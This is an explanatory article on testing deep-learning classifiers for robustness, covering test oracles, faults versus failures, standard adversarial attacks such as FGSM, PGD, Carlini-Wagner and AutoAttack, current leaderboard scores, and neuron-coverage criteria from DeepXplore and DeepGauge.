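# Testing deep-learning models for robustness: adversarial attacks, neuron coverage and behavioural consistency

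## What robustness tests measure and what counts as a failure

Robustness testing examines how a system behaves when its inputs are unusual, damaged or hostile. For a deep-learning model, the kind of program behind most image and speech recognition, this means running the model on inputs that differ from those its developers tuned it on and counting the unacceptable answers. The field is fairly young. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing machine-learning systems and found that 85% had appeared since 2016 and that 93 centred on correctness or robustness.

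Three kinds of test recur in this literature. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the model err. Neuron coverage measures how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised. Consistency checks compare a model's answers on inputs that should get the same answer. Each produces a number before release, and developers would like to use that number to predict how often the model will fail afterwards. A convenient example of such a model is a road-sign classifier, which assigns each image from a car's camera to a type of sign.

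### From photograph to answer

A neural network is a long calculation in layers, and a deep one has several layers between input and output. The road-sign classifier takes in the pixel values of a photograph and puts out one probability for each type of sign, perhaps 0.97 for "stop" and 0.02 for "yield". Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a short formula. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs a₁, a₂ and so on, plus a constant called the bias, with an activation function φ on top:

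activation = φ(bias + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3. If the two neurons before it output 0.8 and 0.5, the sum and the activation are both 0.8. If they output 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is −0.4 and the activation is zero, so the neuron has no influence on the next layer. Early layers typically pick out edges and colours, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepXplore*, and later layers combine these into larger features such as wheels or headlights.

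Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. For classifiers, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a stop sign has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the average loss over the training photographs, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many attacks apply the same calculation to the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

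### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers normally keep some labelled photographs out of training and report the share that the finished network gets right. They use this share to estimate how well the network will do on future data, which are not yet available. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model h as the probability that it gives the true answer on such data: E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], where h(x) is the model's answer and c(x) the true one.

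A held-out test set gives a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new data from the same source. If a classifier reads 9,800 of 10,000 held-out photographs correctly, its true accuracy on photographs from that source is very probably within 0.3 percentage points of 98%. The estimate doesn't apply to photographs from other sources. Even within the same source, an average hides rare conditions. If ten of the 10,000 photographs show signs under snow and the classifier misreads all ten, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which no one would notice.

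Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. It can lower accuracy even when the model hasn't changed. If the classifier correctly classifies 99% of signs in daylight and 80% at night, its accuracy on a test set with 95% daylight photographs is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98%. In a northern December, with half the driving after dark, the same classifier's accuracy is 89.5%.

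That kind of shift is relatively benign, because a tester who has recorded the lighting can recalculate the overall result with the new proportions. But if the model is used in conditions that the test set lacks, such as with a new camera or another country's sign designs, the tester has no results for those conditions to reweight. Zhang and colleagues add that tests on stored data also miss problems that arise only in operation, such as lost data and delayed calls, so they treat monitoring after release as a necessary second stage of testing.

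### Why methods for ordinary software carry over badly

The branches in a conventional program often correspond to requirements. For example, code that sounds a warning when the car exceeds the speed limit has one branch for "too fast" and another for "not too fast", and a tester can check that the tests run both. This check, called code coverage, shows which branches have not been tested, but it cannot prove the program correct.

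A road-sign classifier puts every photograph through the same multiplications and additions, and what it has learned about stop signs is stored in its weights rather than in a separate branch of code. Pei and colleagues showed that code coverage means little for such systems. In most of those they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which introduced a tool for generating tests automatically, also rejects naive branch coverage for neural networks and looks for other quantities to cover.

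Two assumptions that make code coverage useful also fail for neural networks, according to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021). The first is that inputs which exercise the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err, break this assumption because two nearly identical photographs can receive different answers. The second is that more varied inputs will reach more of the program, but in a network they do not necessarily raise coverage.

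There is also no written specification to test against. No document defines, pixel by pixel, which images count as stop signs, and if one existed there would be little need for a network. The labelled data serve as the specification, so a mistake in the data can be as serious as a mistake in the code. A programmer can correct one branch of a program without changing the rest, but retraining the classifier on more snowy photographs may change every weight in it, including those that worked well for dry signs.

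### The test oracle problem

A test is useful only if someone can judge its result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the test oracle problem as the difficulty of doing so for a given input. They compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. In general, a real oracle cannot be both sound, meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete, meaning that it accepts everything that is correct.

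For road signs, the obvious oracle is a person with a list of sign types. But human labelling is expensive, and a test generator can produce photographs far faster than people can label them. In other fields, even experts struggle. Pei and colleagues point out that a security professional will have trouble telling whether a file is malicious without executing it.

A second classifier can replace the person as the oracle. If two networks disagree about a photograph, at least one of them is wrong, and finding this out requires no label. Sekhon tried this kind of oracle and found that it sometimes accepted a wrong answer because several models agreed on it, and sometimes flagged a right one. In Barr's terms, it was neither sound nor complete. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites 1986 work by Knight and Leveson as evidence that separately written programs can contain the same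 errors, and networks that share training data are even more likely to make the same errors.

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* also attributes the oracle problem partly to randomness, arguing that a learning system may give different outputs for the same input at different times. Randomness seems to be the smaller part of the problem for a road-sign classifier. Once the weights are fixed after training, the classifier gives essentially the same answer for the same image every time, but the tester still may not know whether that answer is right.

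The remaining option is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a model's answers should relate to one another. For example, if a model labels a photograph of a stop sign "stop", it should give a slightly brighter version the same label. Barr and colleagues class such rules as partial oracles because testers can use them to judge some cases but not others.

### Faults and failures

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) takes its definitions from older work on dependable computing. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from the correct service, and a fault is the root cause of a failure. Suppose the classifier's training photographs included no snow-covered stop signs, and the network learned to treat a white, roundish shape as "yield". The fault is that learned rule and the gap in the data behind it. A failure occurs each time the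 car misreads a snow-covered stop sign. The fault is still there in July, but it causes no failures because there is no snow on the signs.

What counts as a failure depends on whether the tester is evaluating the classifier or the whole car. The classifier may misread a sign in one camera frame while the car still behaves correctly, because its software takes a majority vote over five frames. If the classifier errs on 2% of frames and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong for fewer than one sign in 10,000. If the errors all stem from snow on the sign, all five frames are wrong and the vote is wrong for 2% of signs. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a test report that gives only this rate omits how often the vote is wrong, which is what a car maker most needs to know.

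*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) notes that a failure in ordinary software generally implies a fault. One fault may cause failures in a single region of inputs or in many separate ones. A misclassification by a neural network is weaker evidence of a fault, because no one expects a classifier to be right every time. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) states explicitly that a single misclassification does not show a defect. For example, mud may have hidden a sign so completely that neither a person nor a model could identify it.

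Many failures can stem from one fault, so the ranking of test suites can depend on which of the two is counted. Suppose one suite exposes 100 misread signs, all stop signs under snow, while another exposes 40 that stem from snow, glare, graffiti and an unfamiliar typeface. The second suite reveals more faults despite producing fewer failures. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call comparisons by failure rate "highly misleading" for this reason.

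Counting faults instead requires a way to tell them apart, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues concede that the notion of a fault is "elusive" in a network, so they estimate the number. They gather the misclassified images, describe each one by features taken from a separate, pre-trained image network, and group similar images with a clustering algorithm. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test suite gets credit for finding it if the suite includes at least one image from that cluster. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the same procedure and check the clusters partly by eye. The procedure is a sensible fix for a bad measure, but the resulting "number of faults" depends on the clustering algorithm's settings and on the assumption that images that look alike fail for the same reason.

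Planting a fault avoids that assumption. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a training set of castles and palaces in which every building under a clear sky was labelled "palace" and every building under cloud was labelled "castle", so that the network would rely on the weather. The experimenters then knew what the fault was and could check whether newly generated test images revealed it. The test is less realistic, however, because real training data is rarely biased so neatly.

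Developers tend to use "fault" for something more ordinary. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) classifies the mistakes practitioners make when they build these systems. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the taxonomy draws on 1,059 posts and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub and on interviews with 20 developers, and it contains 92 types of fault. Typical repairs change the activation function of the last layer or replace the loss function. Public bug reports alone give an incomplete picture of what goes wrong, since the taxonomy would have missed 27 of its most specific categories without the interviews.

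### What each family of tests can find out

Zhang and colleagues express robustness as a system's correctness on normal inputs minus its correctness after some disturbance. This difference is useful, but the level of correctness matters too. A classifier that is right on 60% of clean photographs and 60% of altered ones has a difference of zero, so it looks perfectly robust even though it is too inaccurate to use in a car.

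Testers run adversarial attacks to test a model's worst-case behaviour on inputs close to a given one. For example, they start with a photograph of a stop sign that the classifier reads correctly, set a perturbation budget (the largest change allowed, such as 2% of the pixel range for each pixel), and search within that budget for a version that the classifier misreads. Finding one proves that a harmful input exists close to the original, but doesn't show how often a camera will record that input.

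Neuron coverage measures how much of the network the tests have activated. If some neurons become active only for temporary roadwork signs and the test suite contains none, coverage may reveal the gap. The score depends on the test suite as much as on the model, so a tester can raise it by adding photographs, without changing the model's weights or finding any errors.

Consistency checks test whether similar inputs get similar outputs. Pei and colleagues report a failure in DAVE-2, Nvidia's self-driving platform. The network correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same photograph was slightly darker. Testers didn't need a label to see that something was wrong. These checks can still miss errors, because a classifier that outputs "stop" for every photograph is perfectly consistent.

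### Three levels of predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a score from before release predicts the failures that people observe afterwards. The weakest form is correct ranking, where the model with the better score also fails less under the same conditions of use. That is enough for choosing between two suppliers. A more useful score also predicts whether failures will rise or fall when the developers update the model or the conditions change. The most demanding form is predicting the failure rate, meaning the number of failures per 10,000 signs. Anyone deciding whether a classifier is safe enough to use at all needs this rate, because the best of four candidates may still be unacceptable.

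The figures below are invented. Four classifiers go through one test on altered photographs before release, and a car maker then counts the road signs they misread in June and in December.

| Classifier | Altered test photographs misread | Failures per 10,000 signs if the test rate held | Observed in June | Observed in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 400 | 6 | 21 |
| B | 8% | 800 | 9 | 30 |
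| C | 15% | 1,500 | 40 | 95 |
| D | 30% | 3,000 | 55 | 160 |

The test ranks the four classifiers correctly in both months. It misses the increase in failures, because its scores stay the same from June to December while every classifier's failures more than double. Its estimates of the failure rate are also far off, by a factor of 67 for classifier A in June.

Scaling the forecasts by a constant does not make them accurate. If the car maker scales them to match classifier A in June, the forecast for C becomes about 23 failures per 10,000 signs, but the true figure is 40 in June and 95 in December. Scaling fails because a failure rate depends on both how often the model errs under each condition and how common that condition is on the road, and tests on altered photographs can measure only how often the model errs.

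## How adversarial attacks measure robustness

An adversarial attack measures a classifier's robustness as the share of photographs it still classifies correctly after a program has searched for a change to each one that would cause an error. The result therefore depends on the rules of the search as well as the classifier.

### The threat model and robust accuracy

The threat model defines what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in images and see the network's outputs, or create altered images using a similar network and hope that they fool both.

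The attacker's knowledge alone can change the robustness score substantially. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 46% of the photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box attacks that used images altered using other networks.

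The threat model also specifies whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one. It is easier to make a model misclassify a stop sign than to make it classify the sign as "speed limit 80", so a model looks more robust if the tester counts only that particular error.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every permitted change. With h(x) for the model's answer, c(x) for the true one and δ for the change, it is

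robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[h(xᵢ + δ) = c(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals one if the model's answer is right and zero if it is wrong. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Because the formula takes the minimum over δ, an image counts as wrong if any change within the budget makes the model misclassify it. The budget also includes δ = 0, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the model gets right.

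Mądry and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the permitted change δ to an image x that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label. The loss changes gradually, so it can guide a search program towards an error, whereas a count of right and wrong answers stays the same until an error occurs. Adversarial training, the most common defence, uses the same formula. Developers generate these altered images during training and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

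### Two ways to measure a small change

An image file stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three values by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01 and leaves the rest unchanged, the L-infinity distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is about 0.044.

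The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The usual L2 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing all of them by the full L-infinity budget gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move all the values by only about 2.3 steps each, or a single value by half its range. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that testing with only one distance can hide a model's worst failures, so it runs separate attacks for L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of the sizes of the changes).

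*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger budget makes an attack more likely to succeed but also easier to see. For one type of network trained on attacked images, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. Because robust accuracy depends so heavily on the budget, a figure reported without it is almost meaningless.

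Neither distance closely matches how similar two images look to people. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large distance on both measures, though nobody would notice. Mądry and colleagues use L-infinity but leave better measures of visual similarity to future work.

### The fast gradient sign method

The oldest of the standard attacks came from an argument about linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such models fail under attack because many tiny changes to the input can all push the output in the same direction.

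Suppose a linear road-sign model has 1,000 input features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and outputs "stop" whenever the total score is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5. An attacker who may change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, all by the full 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the model no longer outputs "stop". Changing each feature in the same direction by anything over 0.05 would also have been enough.

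In general, the score can move by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. An attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger image with the same budget per feature. Random changes are much less harmful because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each 0.1 change in the example, the score typically moves by about 0.03, and a move of 0.5 is practically impossible. So a model can handle camera noise well and still fail under attack.

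Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient instead, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss rises as that value increases:

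x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The program runs the photograph through the network, works backwards to get the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. It can ignore the sizes of the entries because L-infinity limits the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker loses nothing by changing each one by the full ε. L2 limits the combined change across all pixels, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for this case that keeps the gradient's proportions and rescales its length.

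FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, yet it made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slope changes at each border between them. The straight line from a photograph to its FGSM version crossed many of these borders, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a linear model but only a rough guide for a deep network.

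### Projected gradient descent

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker should check it more than once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues published a version in 2016, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test a year later. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel value of 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient changes direction after the second step, the value turns back, which FGSM cannot do.

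The search can still get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though another image within the budget has a higher one. The tester therefore starts PGD from several random points and keeps the most harmful result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that they could have missed an isolated image with a much higher loss.

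### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD gives a yes-or-no answer for a budget set in advance. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), asked how small a change could be and still cause an error. In its simplest form, their L2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, Z_correct − Z_other)

Z_correct is the network's raw score for the correct class, before the last layer turns the scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the remaining classes. If "stop" scores 7.2 and "yield" scores 5.9, the second term is 1.3 times c, and it reaches zero once the two scores are equal. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing an error. If c is too small, the search barely changes the photograph and causes no error, while a c that is too large leads to a bigger change than necessary.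 The program tries a series of values to find the smallest c that produces an error.

The result is a distance for each image, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. A tester can use these distances to estimate robust accuracy at any L2 budget by counting the images whose distance is larger than the budget. But the attack takes far more computing time than FGSM because it repeats a long search for every value of c.

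### AutoAttack

All these searches have settings, and a tester who picks a poor step size or too few steps will overestimate the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks with the same settings for every model.

AutoAttack includes two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other raises a ratio of differences between raw scores, which helps when a network's scores are very large. Suppose a network gives "stop" a raw score of 5 and "yield" a score of 3. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decision, but its probability for "stop" then rounds to exactly 1. The usual loss and its gradient become zero, so ordinary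 PGD has no direction to follow. The ratio stays the same, and so does its gradient.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, much like Carlini and Wagner's attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image, checks the network's scores and keeps the changes that move the network closer to an error, so it can succeed where the gradient is useless or misleading.

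AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under each of two attacks, but only 50 correctly under both. Its robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone and 50% against the pair.

Researchers still report older attacks alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. New attacks keep appearing, although the one in *SDM* (2026) produces roughly the same results as AutoAttack.

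### Why robust accuracy is an upper estimate

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable on a particular image, but it cannot prove that the model is robust, because it checks only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph could only be raised or lowered by the maximum allowed amount, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations, and PGD checks a few hundred or a few thousand points. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can be certain an attack has found the most harmful example.

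Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value. Suppose a classifier reads 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack finds harmful changes for 240 of them, so the measured robust accuracy is 70%. A better attack that finds harmful changes for another 30 lowers it to 67%, and no attack can raise it. Only a mathematical certificate, a proof that no permitted change alters the answer, can give a lower limit.

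Several published scores have been corrected in this way. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, now lists it at 44.04%. Less thorough testing raises scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

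AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step to a trained network, achieved 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the filtering step, reduced this to 73.10%. Adaptive attacks have reduced the accuracy of some published defences by far more than two points. For this reason, RobustBench lists the "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, and its maintainers invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks. They also exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image, because such defences often just make the gradient harder to use.

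### Current scores for image classifiers

The table gives the leading RobustBench models in 2026. The first two rows come from the leaderboard as it stood in April and use the best known robust accuracy. The last two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 RobustBench models in July and ranked them by AutoAttack alone. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

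| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% (best known) |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% (best known) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack) |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |

The undefended network that RobustBench lists for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training has improved greatly on this, but for about 20% of the photographs, the best model still classifies the original correctly and misclassifies a version whose colour values each differ by at most eight steps out of 255.

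The last two rows are somewhat suspect because both models use MeanSparse, and the three MeanSparse models on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists each lost between 2.2 and 3.1 points under the adaptive attack. The choice of attack also changes which model leads on CIFAR-10, where MeanSparse ranks first by AutoAttack but second by best known accuracy.

Some higher reported accuracies are not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a one-billion-parameter network. The developers made these measurements themselves, and outsiders have had less opportunity to attack these models than those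 on the leaderboard.

Progress has slowed and now requires a great deal of computation. Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still gives 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model that reached 74% was trained on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a trend to their results, which suggests that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

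Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean images. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.50%, almost six points above the leading robust model, and on ImageNet the gap is 12.2 points. Part of this difference comes from comparing models with different designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models lose between 3.5 and 17.5 points on average, depending on the dataset and budget. This loss can outweigh the added robustness for a car maker that expects snow more often than deliberate attacks.

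### Attacks on text

People attacked text classifiers before deep image networks. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another filter.

An attacker has to change text by whole characters or words, so they can use the gradient to find a promising replacement but can't move towards it in small steps. Character-level attacks swap, insert or delete letters, or use lookalikes such as the digit 1 for the letter l. *HotFlip* (2017), by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses the gradient to estimate which single-letter replacement would raise the loss most. These attacks often produce visible typing errors, which a spelling checker may repair before the text reaches the classifier.

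Word-level attacks are designed to keep the text fluent. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each one is deleted. It then tries replacing words with near-synonyms, starting with the most important word, until the classifier's answer changes. It discards candidates that are the wrong part of speech or that, according to a separate language model, change the meaning of the sentence too much. For instance, replacing "dull" with "muted" in a film review might change the classifier's answer from a correct "negative" to "positive".

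The budget is harder to set for text than for images. Changing each pixel value in an image by 8/255 almost never turns a stop sign into something else, so the original label still applies. In text, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing one letter turns "the doctor has not arrived" into "the doctor has now arrived", and a classifier is right to change its answer. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" changes most of the letters but hardly any of the meaning. Distance between word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, is also unreliable, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and their vectors can therefore be close together.

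Testers therefore add a second model to check whether the altered sentences keep their meaning, but this brings back the oracle problem, because that model also makes mistakes. The classifier's robustness score is too low if the second model accepts sentences whose correct label has changed, and too high if it rejects valid attacks. Unlike robust accuracy for images, the score can be wrong in either direction unless people check the altered sentences.

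Text has an advantage over images because the set of permitted changes can be small enough to search completely. If a sentence has 20 words, each word has ten approved synonyms and the attacker may replace at most two words, there are 19,200 altered versions. A tester can run all of them, and if the classifier gets every one right, no attack within those limits can succeed. With no limit on the number of replacements, the same sentence has more than 10²⁰ versions, which is too many to test, so a failed search does not prove that no attack exists.

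## How neuron coverage is calculated

To calculate neuron coverage, a tester runs every test input through the network, records each neuron's activation, and calculates the share of neurons, or of some finer unit, that the tests exercised. This requires no labels, but it requires access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups coverage criteria by the unit they count: a single neuron, several neurons in one layer, or neurons in different layers. For most criteria, the score is the number of units covered divided by the total.

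### The analogy with code coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 along with DeepXplore, a program that generates tests to increase it. They first describe a conventional program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular number. Random tests are very unlikely to include that number, but a code coverage report would at least show that the faulty line had never run. They treat a neuron with an output near zero like a line that has not run, because such an output barely affects later layers.

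Their example is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to reveal the error, because few of them show red noses.

Neuron coverage may miss this error too. It counts neurons one at a time, so separate images of a pale face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons, and a test suite can score 100% without including an image of a clown. Detecting this gap requires a criterion that counts combinations of neurons, and there are far more combinations than neurons.

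Pei and colleagues also checked whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Activations therefore carry some information about which learned rules the network applied, but the match is loose. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron doesn't always correspond to one recognisable feature.

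### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task and some unlabelled images to start from. Suppose three road-sign classifiers all read a photograph as "stop". The program picks one of them at random and searches for a version of the photograph that this classifier reads as something else while the other two still answer "stop". At the same time, it picks a neuron that no test has activated yet and tries to activate it. It combines both aims in one number, which it makes as large as possible:

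F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁ · F₃(x) + λ₂ · a(x)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities that the three classifiers give to "stop" for image x, and a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The third classifier is the one picked. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, which Pei and colleagues mostly set to 1 and 0.1 for images. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the activation is 0.1, the total is 1.01. If changing the image moves the probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.3 and the activation to 0.6, the total rises to 1.36.

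DeepXplore finds such changes by gradient ascent. Like PGD, it adjusts the pixels in repeated steps, but it does so to raise this total instead of the loss. Once the classifiers disagree, it saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to the next photograph. It stops when the saved images reach the coverage the tester asked for.

The program restricts the type of change by adjusting the gradient before each step, instead of using the usual perturbation budget. One setting allows only brightening or darkening the whole image by the same amount, and another allows only adding small black rectangles, which imitate dirt on the lens. For Android malware detectors, the program can add entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists the app's components and permissions) but not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

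The method works only if the networks differ enough to classify some inputs differently. When Pei and colleagues trained a pair of digit classifiers on sets that differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore ran for 1,000 steps without finding an input that the two classified differently. Classifiers from two suppliers would differ far more.

### Criteria for single neurons

Neuron coverage (NC) in its original form is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold t:

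NC = (number of neurons n with activation(n, x) > t for some test x) / (total number of neurons)

The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it, but the accompanying text and results make clear that one test is enough.

The other single-neuron criteria come from Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*. They compare each activation with the lowest and highest values that the neuron produced on the training data. As an example, take a layer of four neurons that all had a training range of 0 to 1, and a test suite of three photographs with these activations:

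| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

At a threshold of 0.5, neurons 1 and 2 count as activated and neurons 3 and 4 don't, so NC is 50%. It would be 75% at a threshold of 0.4 and 25% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues also rescale the activations in some networks, so that for each input the weakest neuron in a layer gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. For the second photograph, this raises neuron 2 from 0.65 to 0.91, which increases NC at a threshold of 0.75 from 25% to 50%. Two testers who choose different thresholds or scaling can therefore report different scores for the same network and photographs.

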